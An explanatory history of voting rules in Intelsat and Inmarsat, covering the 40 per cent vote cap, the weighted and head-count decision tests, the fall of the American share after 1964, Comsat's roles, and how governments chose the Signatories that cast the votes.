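No Governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the Board's total voting participation. The negotiators agreed on this limit as part of the bargain over the American vote. Any votes above the limit went to the other Governors in equal parts.

The cap was 40 per cent of the votes represented on the Board, which usually added up to less than 100 because ordinary domestic traffic produced investment shares without votes and some small Signatories might have no Governor. The cap could therefore affect a Signatory whose investment share was below 40 per cent. If the votes on the Board added up to 85, for example, a Governor with a voting participation of 36 had 42.4 per cent of them and exceeded the cap.

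Dividing the excess votes equally favoured small members. If the largest Governor had 5 votes too many on a Board of twenty, each of the other nineteen received 0.26 of a vote. That hardly mattered to a Governor with 10 votes, but it doubled the weight of a regional Governor with 0.25. The cap did not change anyone's investment share, so the largest Signatory still paid for its full percentage of the capital.

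### Two ways to pass a decision

The Board had to try to agree unanimously. If it could not, it could pass a substantive decision, such as a budget, a set of charges or a large contract, in either of two ways:

- **By weight:** at least four Governors voted in favour and together held at least two-thirds of the Board's total voting participation.
- **By head count:** all the Governors except three voted in favour, regardless of their weight.

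Both tests applied to the whole Board, including Governors who were absent or did not vote, so not voting had the same effect as voting against a proposal. Under the interim agreements, routine questions had needed only a majority of the votes cast.

The quorum rule followed almost the same pattern. The Board could meet if a majority of the Governors attended and held two-thirds of the voting weight, or if all but three attended, so one large member could not stop the Board's work by staying away.

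On procedural questions, each Governor had one vote, and decisions required a simple majority of those present and voting. The Chairman ruled on whether a question was procedural or substantive, but two-thirds of the Governors present and voting, with one vote each, could overrule him. This kept the largest investors from using their voting weight to decide which rule applied.

Intelsat could build separate satellites for particular members, for instance for a country's domestic telephone network. It could pay for them from the common capital only if every Signatory agreed, a stricter requirement than either test. Otherwise the members that wanted the satellites had to finance and own them.

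### An example with ten Governors

If a Board had ten Governors with 100 votes in total, and one of them held 45, the 5 votes over the cap of 40 would be divided equally among the other nine, giving each about 0.56 of a vote more.

| Governor | Votes before the cap | Votes after the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 40.00 |
| B | 15 | 15.56 |
| C | 10 | 10.56 |
| D | 8 | 8.56 |
| E | 6 | 6.56 |
| F | 5 | 5.56 |
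| G | 4 | 4.56 |
| H | 3 | 3.56 |
| I | 2 | 2.56 |
| J | 2 | 2.56 |

A proposal now needs the support of either four Governors with at least 66.67 votes or any seven Governors. The next table shows whether some possible alliances could pass a proposal.

| Governors in favour | Number | Votes | Enough weight and at least four Governors? | At least seven Governors? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
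| A, B, C | 3 | 66.1 | No | No | Fails |
| A, B, C, J | 4 | 68.7 | Yes | No | Passes |
| A, C, D, E | 4 | 65.7 | No | No | Fails |
| A, C, D, E, F | 5 | 71.2 | Yes | No | Passes |
| B to J | 9 | 60.0 | No | Yes | Passes |
| D to J | 7 | 33.9 | No | Yes | Passes |
| B to G | 6 | 51.3 | No | No | Fails |

The three largest Governors fall just short of two-thirds of the votes. They would have failed even with more votes, because the rule requires at least four Governors. If A, B and C had held 40, 20 and 15 votes, for example, their total would have been 75, but they would still have needed the support of a fourth Governor.

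Without A, the other nine Governors have only 60 votes, too few to pass a proposal by weight. They can still pass one by head count, with two Governors to spare. The seven smallest can even outvote the three largest, although the seven have barely a third of the votes.

To block a proposal, A therefore needs three other Governors, of any size, to withhold their support. If the three smallest, H, I and J, side with A, the remaining six Governors are too few for the head count, and their 51.3 votes are too few by weight. H, I and J are as useful to A for blocking as the three largest Governors after A. A group without A can also block, but it needs at least four Governors who together hold more than a third of the votes, such as B, C, D and one other.

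The cap makes less difference here than the head count, which is the only way the others can act without A. With either 45 votes or 40, A has more than a third of the total and can stop any proposal from passing by weight. The cap mainly makes it harder for A to get its own proposals through. Before the cap, A, C, D and E would have had 69 votes, enough to pass a proposal without B. After it they have 65.7, so they need a fifth Governor. Lowering the cap to 35 per cent would have made that even harder, but A could still have stopped any proposal from passing by weight.

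The head count ended the veto the United States had held under the interim agreements. From 1973, no member could block the Board's ordinary business alone, whatever its investment share.

The head count was harder to meet on a larger Board than on a Board of ten, because the rule allowed only three Governors to hold out, whatever the Board's size. On a Board of ten, seven had to agree, or 70 per cent. With the twenty Governors that the treaty aimed for, seventeen had to agree, or 85 per cent, and with five regional Governors as well, twenty-two out of twenty-five, or 88 per cent. The largest member could still block approval by head count if only three others withheld their support, and on a Board of twenty-five it could seek those three among twenty-four other Governors.

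## Why did the American share of the vote fall, and how far?

The United States held 61 per cent of Intelsat's votes in August 1964 and about a fifth of its investment thirty years later. At least half of that fall had happened by February 1973, when the definitive agreements replaced the fixed quotas. Most of the rest probably happened because satellite traffic grew faster elsewhere than in the United States. American officials had expected to lose influence in the renegotiation, and by late 1968 they were asking what they could get in return for giving up their veto.

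### What Washington had promised

The interim agreements obliged the United States to call a conference on permanent terms. According to Forethought, those terms had to keep the principle of a single global system, admit any member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect the investors' money, and let every member state contribute to policy. None of these conditions fixed anyone's share of the vote, so a treaty that left the United States with 51 per cent, or with a veto, could arguably have met them all.

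Forethought describes the promise as a concession that secured a quick agreement on terms that favoured the United States. American negotiators expected the permanent terms to be worse for them. The Interim Committee sent its report on the alternatives in December 1968, and the conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969.

### The opening positions on votes

The United States made its first proposals in October 1967. Investment would be based on use and votes on investment, but no country would have more than half of the votes. Important decisions would require two-thirds. Comsat could no longer have passed routine decisions without an ally, but it would have kept its veto over important ones. Doyle and Miller (1968), two State Department officials, expected in *INTELSAT Conference Issues* that traffic would give the United States more than a third of the votes, enough to block any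 important decision, for at least the next three to five years.

The link between investment and use also had a financial purpose. A member whose share of satellite use exceeded its quota paid more in charges than it received back as an owner, while a member that used less than its quota gained. A conference paper in *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* explains that adjusting quotas regularly would stop the gap between use and quota from growing and would reduce the transfers between members.

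The European Conference on Satellite Communications, whose members had negotiated as a bloc in 1964, replied in October 1968. It accepted some weighting but wanted the largest and smallest votes to be closer together than the corresponding investment shares. It also insisted that the largest investor, even with the support of the second and third largest, should not be able to force or block a decision.

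The next table compares these positions with the rules that the members adopted in 1971.

| Question | American proposals, 1967–1968 | European position, October 1968 | Rules of 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large could one vote be? | 50 per cent | Votes closer together than shares | 40 per cent, with any excess divided equally |
| Who could pass an important decision? | Members with two-thirds of the votes | Not the three largest by themselves | Four Governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three Governors |
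| Who could block one? | The United States alone | Not even the three largest together | At least four Governors |

The Europeans obtained almost exactly what they had asked for, since the three largest investors could neither impose a decision nor block one.

Smaller countries wanted larger shares as well as better rules. From early 1966 the Interim Committee admitted small countries with a share of 0.05 per cent, whatever use they expected to make of the satellites. Doyle and Miller attribute this to the small countries' continued pressure for more than token membership. In October 1967 the United States proposed a minimum share of 0.025 per cent, but it later raised this to 0.05 per cent. Doyle and Miller add that almost every member had asked at some point for a larger share, even though it cost more.

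Small members also had difficulty getting seats. Thirteen Arab countries had combined their shares to reach the 1.5 per cent needed for a place on the Interim Committee. In June 1968 the United States proposed that any five members be allowed to share a representative regardless of their investment, which would have given the thirteen countries two representatives but no more votes than their shares provided. The negotiators later adopted this rule but required the members of each group to come from one region.

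The two sides also disagreed about which body should decide. The Europeans wanted an assembly of states to be the organisation's highest body and to take its political decisions. American officials were happy to give an assembly functions that would "enhance its prestige and sense of reality", provided the real power stayed with the governing body, where votes were weighted. They accepted that a weak assembly would have to give each country one vote. If it were to make more important decisions, they might insist on a weighted majority too.

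### How the negotiators reached 40 per cent

By November 1968, three months before the conference, Doyle and Miller had concluded that "permanent arrangements including a U.S. veto are not obtainable", because they expected the Europeans, and probably others, to object too strongly. They therefore considered how to give up the veto.

The options were to reduce the American vote or to leave it alone and add a rule that one, two or three members could not block a decision by themselves. The officials much preferred the rule because the United States would keep its full weight when it wanted to pass something. They were willing to go as far as barring any two members from blocking a decision, since Washington could almost certainly find two or more others who would not want to overrule it on an important matter. In the end the United States accepted both a reduced vote and a stricter rule.

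Officials who wanted to keep the veto thought that American investment and leadership justified it. If the United States did give it up, they wanted something of similar value in return, such as a guarantee that Comsat would remain manager for a set number of years. The final settlement included something close to this. Forethought reports that management passed from Comsat to Intelsat itself only after a transition that lasted until 1979. This suggests, but does not prove, that the negotiators traded the veto for the transition period.

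The conference's procedure made the veto harder to defend. In 1964 a small group had agreed on everything by consensus, but Intelsat now had 63 members. A separate paper in *INTELSAT Conference Issues* recommended giving each government one vote and requiring a two-thirds majority for decisions on the treaty's content. It rejected weighted voting at the conference because other members would resent the proposal and see it as proof that the United States meant to dominate Intelsat.

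If all 63 members voted under such a rule, 22 of them could block a text. The European Conference had 22 member governments in 1964, so a united Europe might have been able to stop any treaty that preserved the American veto. The United States could also block a new treaty, because its quota was large enough to keep the treaty from taking effect. So neither side could replace the interim agreements against the other's will. Deadlock would have left the American majority in place, so the legal rules alone do not easily explain the concession.

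The first session lasted until 21 March 1969 and ended without a treaty. The conference's index, *List of Documents* (1969), records a joint proposal by Canada, West Germany and India on voting in the governing body, and another by Britain. Australia, Belgium and Chile proposed a structure with four levels, the number Intelsat eventually had. Observers from the Soviet Union, Poland and other communist states also made statements.

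A preparatory committee met three times during 1969 to narrow the alternatives. At the second session of the conference, in February and March 1970, Japan and Australia offered a compromise that Forethought describes as promising. They were well placed to mediate because the United States had relied on them in 1964 as possible allies against a united Europe. An international working group drafted a treaty from the compromise during the rest of the year. The final session opened on 14 April 1971. Delegates needed a two-thirds majority to amend any part still unsettled, and they agreed on the text in May.

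Forethought records the 40 per cent limit but not how the negotiators chose it. The limit falls between the 50 per cent that Washington had proposed and the share of a third or more that it expected its traffic to justify. To pass a decision by a two-thirds weighted vote, the United States would have needed the support of members with 16.7 per cent of the votes if it held 50 per cent, and 26.7 per cent if it held 40. But if American traffic justified only a little over a third of the votes, the cap did not reduce the American share.

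### How far the share fell

The American figures before 1973 are quotas, which were also shares of the vote. Most of the later figures are investment shares, which could differ from shares of the vote on the Board.

COMSAT's *Form 10-K* (1994), an annual filing for American investors, gives the company's investment share on 1 March of three successive years in the early 1990s. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reported the share in 1996. Intelsat had 85 members in 1971 (*Communication Breakdown?*, an article on its privatisation) and 139 a quarter of a century later (Galloway 1996).

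| Date | American share (per cent) | What the figure measures | Member countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1964 | 61.0 | Quota and votes | 19 in the original list |
| November 1968 | Between 50.6 and 61.0 | Quota and votes | 63 |
| February 1970 | Between 50.6 and 61.0 | Quota and votes | 74 |
| February 1973 | No more than 40 | Votes on the Board | 85 in 1971 |
| March 1992 | 21.9 | Investment share | More than 100 |
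| March 1993 | 21.8 | Investment share | More than 100 |
| March 1994 | 20.2 | Investment share | 131 |
| 1996 | 19 | Investment share | 139 |

Britain had the second-largest quota in 1964, at 8.4 per cent. Comsat was still the largest investor in 1996, but its share had fallen to less than a third of its original level.

The fall was not continuous. The short Aviation Week news item *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%* reports that the company's share had risen by about 2 per cent to 20 per cent. The rise must have come after March 1994, because the company changed its name to Comsat Corporation in June 1993 and its share fell the following March.

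Under the 1971 rules, Comsat needed more than a third of the votes to block a decision by weighted vote. By 1994 its investment share was far below a third. If votes roughly matched investment shares, the other members held nearly 80 per cent and could pass such a decision over American opposition. To pass one itself, Comsat needed the support of members with more than 46 per cent of the votes.

By then the 40 per cent cap no longer had any effect. With a 20.2 per cent share, Comsat could have reached it only if the Governors on the Board represented barely half of all investment.

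### New members, changed rules and growing traffic

The American share fell by 40.8 percentage points between the 1964 quota and the March 1994 investment share. New members, the 1973 rule change and faster traffic growth elsewhere all contributed, but at different times.

Until February 1973, the American share fell mainly because new members joined, but a 17 per cent limit on their combined quotas meant that they could reduce it by at most about 10.4 points. A single new member had little effect. Yugoslavia, which became the 74th member in February 1970, received a quota of 0.10 per cent (COMSAT 1970), which reduced the American share by about 0.05 points.

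The new rules cut the American vote much more abruptly. It had been at least 50.6 per cent under the quotas, and the Board's rules limited it to 40 per cent, so it fell by at least 10.6 points when the Board replaced the Interim Committee. This and the effect of new members together took away at least 21 points, just over half of the overall fall of 40.8 points.

The cap on votes was introduced at the same time as the switch from quotas to measured use, and it may not have been the more important change. If the United States accounted for 38 per cent of the traffic that counted for votes, for example, the switch alone would have taken its vote below 40 per cent.

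After 1973 new members could again reduce the American share, but their effect was smaller than one might expect from their number. Intelsat grew from 85 members in 1971 to 131 in early 1994. If each of the 46 additional members had held the minimum share of 0.05 per cent, together they would have held 2.3 per cent and reduced an American share of 40 per cent by less than one percentage point.

Some newcomers used the satellites much more than that. But to bring the American share down from 40 to 20.2 per cent, the newcomers alone would have to have accounted for about half of all use, or more than 1 per cent each on average. That is hard to believe, because Britain, France, West Germany, Japan, Canada and Italy had all been founders. Most of the decline after 1973 must therefore have come from growing use by countries that already belonged.

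The shares also show roughly how uneven this growth was. If the United States started with 40 per cent of all use, the other members together used 1.5 times as much as it did. When its share had fallen to 20.2 per cent, they used almost four times as much. So if American use had tripled over the period, the other members' use would have grown about eightfold. If the American share had started at one-third instead, their use would have grown about sixfold.

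A country's share of satellite use could also fall while its international traffic grew quickly, because some of that traffic went by cable. COMSAT's 1994 filing lists high-capacity fibre-optic cables along the main routes as competitors. Its three largest customers, AT&T, MCI and Sprint, were part-owners of such cables, which gave them a reason to use their own capacity. A call that moved from satellite to cable reduced satellite use at both ends, so transatlantic cables would have reduced European shares too. Cables lowered the American share only to the extent that American routes moved to them faster than other countries' routes did. That seems likely, since many poorer countries had no cable that could replace a satellite.

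Comsat's share fell from 21.8 to 20.2 per cent in the year to March 1994, too short a time for new members to explain much of the drop. To cause all of it, they would have had to take more than 7 per cent of the whole system in twelve months. Aviation Week reported a later rise in Comsat's share, which also suggests that changes in members' use of the system were responsible, since the entry of new members cannot increase an existing member's share.

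Comsat had no obvious financial reason to want the decline, because Intelsat set its charges to earn its investors a pre-tax return of 16 to 18 per cent. Intelsat's owners' equity was about $1.7 billion at the end of 1993, so the 1.6 percentage points that Comsat lost the following March were worth about $27 million, assuming Intelsat valued the system at close to that figure. Comsat got that capital back but stopped earning a return on it. The rise to 20 per cent may partly reflect a decision to invest more, because Aviation Week attributes the new share to both usage and investment.

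### Why Washington agreed

The promise of 1964 explains why the conference took place, but it explains much less about the result. It required the Americans to negotiate and to let other states influence policy, but not to give up a majority or a veto. They could have held the conference, refused the European demands, and kept their quota while the talks continued.

Intelsat's success may also have made it easier for American officials to accept the final terms, since the system had by then achieved global coverage and brought the prestige they wanted. But it cannot have led them to their earlier positions, because they had offered to limit the American vote to 50 per cent in October 1967 and had judged the veto unobtainable in November 1968, eight months before coverage was complete.

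Other countries' ability to build their own systems is a more plausible explanation. European governments had given up the threat of a rival system in 1964, but that threat may have been more believable by the end of the decade. Forethought reports that the United States wanted to continue the interim ban on regional systems. The definitive agreements instead included a procedure for setting up separate systems, though they kept the language of a single system.

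This evidence is weaker than it first appears. If Washington had given up votes to prevent competition, one would expect it to have received a firm commitment to the single system in return, but it made concessions on both the votes and the single system. Some of the officials who discussed the veto in 1968 warned that it would alienate the Europeans and Latin Americans and discourage the Soviet bloc from taking part, but they did not mention a rival system in that discussion. The two concerns overlap, however, because an alienated Europe might have built a rival system later.

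Competition also cannot explain how votes moved after 1973. A member that sent its traffic through another system reduced its measured use of Intelsat, and so lost investment share and votes there. The yearly recalculation automatically reduced the American share further, without anyone having to threaten to leave.

The United States most likely made the concession because of both the promise and broad opposition to American control. It had to reopen the terms in a conference where it could not outvote the others, and its officials thought that Europe and probably others would reject a veto. They could still have let the talks fail, but they seem to have valued an organisation that other countries would willingly join and use more than the power to block its decisions alone, particularly if Comsat could go on managing the satellites for several years.

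Levy (1975), in *INTELSAT*, asks more broadly whether technology or politics determines the form of international organisations that run a technology, and concludes that both did in this case. A single global agency ran satellite communications at first. As governments learned what else satellites could do, each new use brought political interests that one agency could not accommodate, and several related organisations developed.

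Levy's argument explains why other organisations formed alongside Intelsat better than it explains why votes were redistributed within it. A government that could pursue its interests in a separate body had less need to win votes in Intelsat. The dispute over American control also began before most of the new uses. European governments had objected to it in 1964, when the system existed mainly to carry telephone calls across oceans.

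Wasserman (1979) gives politics a larger role in *Satellite communications*, a doctoral thesis on the years 1961 to 1975. Wasserman argues that bargaining among changing alliances of states and companies determined which technical possibilities were developed, and how quickly. If that is right, a country's use of the satellites depended partly on earlier political choices. Governments and telephone companies also influenced the growth of traffic after 1973 whenever they chose between a satellite circuit and a cable.

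## Who cast the votes: governments or telephone companies?

Signatories, many of them telephone companies or post offices, cast the weighted votes in both organisations. Governments chose the Signatories and could replace them. They also met in a separate assembly, where each government had one vote.

### How a state chose and replaced its Signatory

A state could not join Intelsat until its Signatory had signed the Operating Agreement. Article II of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* let a state choose any telecommunications entity as its Signatory. The *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* required the entity to be subject to the state's jurisdiction.

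Domestic law governed relations between a government and its Signatory, so one government might dictate every vote while another could only advise. Article 4 of the Inmarsat Convention was more specific. It required a Party to give its Signatory whatever guidance and instructions were "appropriate and consistent with its domestic law" to ensure that the Signatory met its responsibilities. The Party also had to prevent the Signatory from violating the Party's own treaty obligations. Neither duty required a government to direct ordinary commercial votes.

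Both Intelsat and Inmarsat required capital from Signatories rather than Parties. Article 4 freed an Inmarsat Party from liability for obligations under the Operating Agreement, so if a private company failed to pay its capital contribution, the other members could not demand the money from its government. The Intelsat Agreement has no equivalent clause. A state that was its own Signatory owed the money directly.

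An Intelsat Signatory also had to apply for approval of every earth station in its country, including those it did not own. It answered to Intelsat if a station broke the technical rules, unless the station belonged to somebody else and the government had agreed to take responsibility for it. Members could not claim against Intelsat or each other for faulty, late or unavailable service.

Under Article XVI, a government could replace its Signatory "for any reason" by sending written notice to the United States government, which kept the treaty's records. The change took effect once the new Signatory had assumed the old one's outstanding obligations and signed the Operating Agreement. Intelsat's procedure for repaying members that left did not apply to a replacement, so the old Signatory had to seek any compensation from its successor or its government.

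A Signatory that wanted to leave had much less freedom. Only its government could send the notice, and sending it meant accepting the decision. The government then had to become the Signatory itself, designate another, or leave Intelsat.

A Signatory whose capital payment was three months late automatically lost its rights but kept its obligations. After another three months, the Board could recommend removing it, and the Meeting of Signatories decided. The state could stay in Intelsat by finding a replacement Signatory, but if the state left, its Signatory had to leave too. The Republic of China (Taiwan) gave notice of withdrawal on 10 September 1976, and the United Nations treaty series lists 10 December as the date it took effect.

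Each state could have only one Signatory at a time. In the 1990s the members considered an amendment to allow "multiple signatory arrangements". A Dutch government record, *Amendment of the Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, lists 68 states that accepted it between December 1995 and January 2004. Intelsat had 139 members in 1996, so 68 is well short of the two-thirds that the treaty required, and the eighteen-month limit on amendments expired long before 2004. The one-Signatory rule therefore almost certainly lasted until privatisation.

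### Ministries, post offices and private companies

In a country where a ministry ran the telephones, the government could sign the Operating Agreement itself. It was then both Party and Signatory, and a minister could instruct its Governor on the Board as they would any other official.

Britain designated a telecommunications operator as its Intelsat Signatory. FCO's *Future of Hong Kong Sino-British Joint Liaison Group* (1989), a British foreign ministry file, says that Britain ratified the Intelsat Agreement in February 1972 and originally designated the Post Office, which by then was a state-owned corporation rather than a government department. The Post Office later withdrew, and the government designated British Telecommunications plc (BT) in its place. The file cites both the withdrawal and the replacement provisions of Article XVI, although a government could replace its Signatory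 without the old one withdrawing first.

The British government sold a majority of BT to private shareholders in 1984. In the same year it reserved the right to attend any Intelsat Board meeting that dealt with government policy. This suggests that ministers expected BT to handle purely commercial meetings alone.

Japan's Signatory was KDD, a company created under a special law in the 1950s to run the country's international calls. Like Comsat, KDD had shareholders and needed to earn a profit, but it also owed its position to the government. For Inmarsat, China also designated a company, the Beijing Maritime Communications and Navigation Company.

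| Signatory | Type of body | Main means of government control |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry | Part of the government | Direct orders |
| British Post Office | State-owned corporation | Public ownership and legislation |
| BT, after 1984 | Company with mostly private shareholders | Regulation, and attendance at Board meetings on policy |
| KDD | Company with shareholders, created under a special law | Regulation |
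| Comsat | Private company authorised by Congress | Regulation, presidential supervision and three presidential directors |

Governors from ministries and private companies voted under the same rules. A 5 per cent vote counted the same whether the Governor casting it represented a ministry and its taxpayers or a private company and its shareholders.

### Where every member had one vote

Besides the Board, where votes were weighted by investment share, Intelsat had two larger bodies in which each member had one vote. Governments met in the Assembly of Parties, normally every two years, and the investors met in the Meeting of Signatories every year.

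Under Article VIII(e) of the Intelsat Agreement, votes in the Meeting of Signatories were equal: "Each Signatory shall have one vote." Some accounts wrongly describe them as weighted, perhaps because the signatories were investors. In both the Assembly and the Meeting, substantive decisions needed two-thirds of the members present and voting, and procedural decisions needed a simple majority.

| Body | What it could decide | Where it could only advise |
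|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | Amendments to the treaty, use of the satellites for specialized services, expulsion of a state, confirmation of the Director General, the structure of the permanent staff | General policy, long-term aims, members' plans for separate international satellites |
| Meeting of Signatories | Amendments to the Operating Agreement, general rules on earth stations, capacity and charges, the capital ceiling, the share needed for a Board seat, removal of a Signatory | Accounts, future programmes, complaints, amendments to the treaty |
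| Board of Governors | Satellite design, contracts, budgets, rates of charge, loans, appointment and dismissal of the Director General | Amendments to the treaty, members' plans for separate satellites |

The one-vote rule could give small investors a lot of power in the Meeting. Intelsat had 131 members in 1994, and 66 made a quorum. If only 66 attended and all voted, 44 could pass a substantive decision. If those 44 all held the minimum share, they would represent only 2.2 per cent of the investment.

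But small investors could more easily reject proposals in the Meeting than make their own. The Meeting adopted general rules for charges and capacity on the Board's recommendation, and the Board had to recommend any increase in the capital ceiling or removal of a Signatory. When the Meeting set the share needed for a Board seat, it had to follow the treaty's ranking procedure.

They could do more through amendments, because any Signatory could propose a change to the Operating Agreement and any state could propose a change to the treaty. Large investors still had some protection. A treaty amendment, like a change to the Operating Agreement, needed acceptance either by two-thirds of the members with two-thirds of the investment, or by 85 per cent of the members. With 131 members, 85 per cent meant 112 states, so 20 states could block the second route by withholding acceptance.

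The Assembly was Intelsat's "principal organ", but it could not run the business. Under Article VI, no organ could interfere with powers that the agreements gave to another. For example, if the Assembly wanted Intelsat to build more capacity for poor countries, it could recommend this to the Board. The Board did not have to agree, but it had to consider the recommendation and report what it had done and why.

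American influence therefore varied between the three bodies. In 1994 Comsat was still the largest investor, but it had one vote out of 131 in the Meeting, and the United States government had one out of 131 in the Assembly.

### Comsat's four roles

Comsat supplied the American capital and cast the American vote. It also managed the satellites until the late 1970s and sold their capacity in the United States. These roles gave it interests that sometimes conflicted.

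As manager, Comsat recommended research, wrote specifications for new satellites, assessed bids and negotiated the contracts. Its own Governor then voted on many of these recommendations. When a member proposed a separate international system, Comsat also had to analyse the technical effect on Intelsat, even though that system might compete with satellites in which Comsat was the largest investor.

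Under Article 15 of the Operating Agreement, only a Signatory could apply for satellite capacity for use in a member's territory, so Comsat, the American Signatory, was the only American seller of Intelsat capacity. AT&T, for example, had to buy from Comsat, which paid Intelsat's charges and set its own prices under American regulation.

This gave Comsat a possible reason to favour higher Intelsat charges. Suppose Comsat accounted for 20 per cent of both the use of Intelsat and the investment in it, and Intelsat raised its total charges by $10 million a year while its costs stayed the same. Comsat would pay $2 million more as a user and receive $2 million more as an owner. If it could also charge its American customers $2 million more, it would gain $2 million a year.

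This incentive was limited because the Operating Agreement tied the return on capital to market rates, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated Comsat's prices, and some customers could use cables instead. Any other Signatory, whether a telephone company or a ministry, could have gained in the same way if it resold capacity to customers with few alternatives.

The government also had to decide which American customers could buy directly from Comsat and which had to go through another carrier. In *Telecommunications Authorized Users, 1969-1972*, a file of US government papers, officials concluded that NASA should keep buying the satellite part of its Apollo communications directly from Comsat, which made the government a customer of the company it supervised. The officials saw no benefit in adding American landline carriers and did not want to jeopardise the space programme's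 existing arrangements.

Comsat's privileged access to the American market remained important until Intelsat was privatised. According to a U.S. Senate report, a 1999 bill would deny Intelsat direct access to American customers until it privatised. The FCC (2002) reports that Comsat stopped being the American Signatory when Intelsat became a private company on 18 July 2001, but remained a major American distributor of Intelsat capacity.

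### How Washington instructed Comsat

The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 required the President to supervise Comsat's dealings with foreign governments and international bodies, to keep them consistent with the national interest and American foreign policy. Comsat had to notify the State Department when it entered business negotiations with a foreign body, and the department had to advise Comsat on foreign policy.

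The FCC regulated the company as a communications carrier. COMSAT reports that this control began in February 1963, the month the company was created, when the FCC approved its first $5 million line of bank credit. President Kennedy had personally approved the articles of incorporation on 31 January. The President also had to report to Congress every year on what happened under the Act.

These powers were broad, but the State Department had few people to use them at first. One official told the COMSAT History Project that for at least a year he was the only person in the department working full-time on international space communications. He also had to deal with the White House space council, NASA, the President's telecommunications adviser and several other offices in his own department. His recollection suggests that the department would have found it difficult to supervise in detail a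 company with its own engineers and negotiators.

Government control was most visible in the negotiations over Intelsat's constitution. In 1964, for example, the State Department went ahead with joint European talks against Comsat's wishes. Comsat probably had more freedom on technical and commercial questions, where it knew more than the officials who supervised it.

### How Comsat gave up the management

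In 1971, the negotiators agreed to replace Comsat gradually as Intelsat's manager. When the new agreements took effect in February 1973, Comsat kept managing Intelsat under its old terms until Intelsat could hire its own staff and sign a management contract with Comsat.

Intelsat then gave part of the work to a Secretary General, who handled the accounts, budgets, traffic forecasts and legal representation, calculated the investment shares, and recommended satellite charges to the Board. Comsat had calculated the initial shares in 1973, including its own, and the change ended that awkward arrangement.

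Under the contract, Comsat kept the technical work of developing and buying satellites, arranging launches and running the control centre. Intelsat reimbursed Comsat's costs and paid it a fixed annual fee, which Comsat had to negotiate with the Board.

The Secretary General could not supervise Comsat, which reported directly to the Board. He or his representative could observe Comsat's major contract negotiations but not take part in them. Intelsat's new staff could therefore learn how the system worked without yet controlling it.

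The treaty set deadlines for the rest of the change:

- **By February 1974:** the Board had to begin a study of permanent management, with reports from at least three consultants from different parts of the world.
- **By the end of 1976:** a Director General had to take office, replace the Secretary General and begin supervising Comsat's contract.
- **By February 1977:** the Board had to send its recommendations to the Assembly.
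- **By February 1978:** the Assembly had to adopt a structure for the permanent staff.
- **By February 1979:** Comsat's contract had to end and the permanent arrangements had to be in place.

The last date matches Forethought's account of a transition that lasted until 1979, though a deadline does not prove that the members met it.

The Board appointed the Director General, and the Assembly had to confirm the appointment. The Board could dismiss him for cause without the Assembly's approval. Under Article XI, he had to contract out technical and operational work as far as practicable, so Comsat could still work for Intelsat, but it no longer had a guaranteed role as manager. Comsat continued to invest and vote as the American member and to sell Intelsat's services in the United States.

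### Hong Kong: one company paid and another voted

Hong Kong was a British territory until 1997, so it could not join either organisation as a state. Britain's membership covered it. A Dutch treaty record, *Convention on the International Mobile Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)*, lists this coverage for Inmarsat as running from 22 August 1979 to 1 July 1997.

BT, Britain's only Inmarsat Signatory, held 15.91 per cent of the investment in February 1989. Of this, 1.43 percentage points came from use by ships registered in Hong Kong. The Cable and Wireless Group, which ran Hong Kong's international communications, provided the capital for that portion, about $3.35 million.

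| Part of BT's Inmarsat share, February 1989 | Percentage points | Who provided the capital | Who represented it on the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong ships | 1.43 | Cable and Wireless | BT |
| All other use | 14.48 | BT | BT |
| Total | 15.91 | | BT |

Cable and Wireless financed about 9 per cent of the British share but had no vote of its own. It sent people to Council meetings as alternates in BT's delegation, so it could argue for Hong Kong's interests inside the British team. If the two companies disagreed, BT still represented the whole 15.91 per cent. The Convention had no procedure for dividing a Signatory's vote between the companies that financed its share.

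Hong Kong's position in Intelsat was similar, but the amounts were larger. In the late 1980s BT held 13.71 per cent of Intelsat's investment. Hong Kong's earth stations accounted for 2.79 percentage points of that, roughly a fifth of the British share, worth about $40.6 million. Most Intelsat members must have held less than 2.79 per cent, because there were more than a hundred of them. Each of those members could vote in the Meeting of Signatories, while Cable and Wireless could attend only as part of BT's delegation.

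BT also applied to Intelsat for approval of Cable and Wireless's earth stations in Hong Kong and for the capacity they used. Intelsat paid BT the return on the whole British investment, and BT passed on Cable and Wireless's part. But the two companies competed, so Cable and Wireless dealt directly with Intelsat on some operational matters to avoid giving BT confidential commercial information.

The British government consulted the Hong Kong government on satellite matters that affected the territory. Hong Kong officials could have joined the British delegation to Inmarsat's Assembly, but by 1989 they had not seen a practical need to do so.

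British officials wanted similar arrangements to continue under Chinese rule. They proposed that Hong Kong's government be able to send an adviser with the Chinese delegation, and that China direct its Signatory to let Hong Kong companies take part. Under the usual rules, Hong Kong's use would have counted towards the Chinese Signatory's share and votes instead of BT's after the change of sovereignty, even if the same ships used the same satellites and Cable and Wireless still supplied the capital.

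## What did Inmarsat do differently?

Inmarsat kept Intelsat's basic arrangement, in which members invested according to use and voted according to investment, but no member had more than 17 per cent on the opening list of shares. The governments that wrote its rules in 1976 also set a lower cap on any one member's vote than Intelsat's and gave themselves a role in choosing the Council. They left out the Intelsat rule that let nearly all the members together pass a decision against the largest investors. The Soviet Union, which had refused to join Intelsat, had the third-largest share on the list.

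### Soviet objections and the new terms

The Soviet Union had three main complaints about Intelsat, according to the CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972), an intelligence memorandum on the rival Soviet system. The biggest was about its share of the votes, which would have been 0.5 per cent if it had joined in 1964, against 61 per cent for the United States. Soviet officials also disliked Intelsat's aim of a single global system, which they considered hostile to their own Molniya satellites. And they objected to the rule that members had to belong to the International Telecommunication Union, which excluded East Germany, North Korea, North Vietnam and the People's Republic of China.

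The *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* partly addressed all three complaints. The Soviet Union, together with Byelorussia and Ukraine, had an initial share of 11 per cent. Any state could join. A member that planned a competing satellite system had to notify Inmarsat, unless the system was for national security, but Inmarsat could respond only with non-binding recommendations.

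Soviet officials also helped draft the rules. *The International Maritime Satellite Organization* (1977), a law journal article, lists both the Soviet Union and the United States in an eleven-country working group at the 1975 conference.

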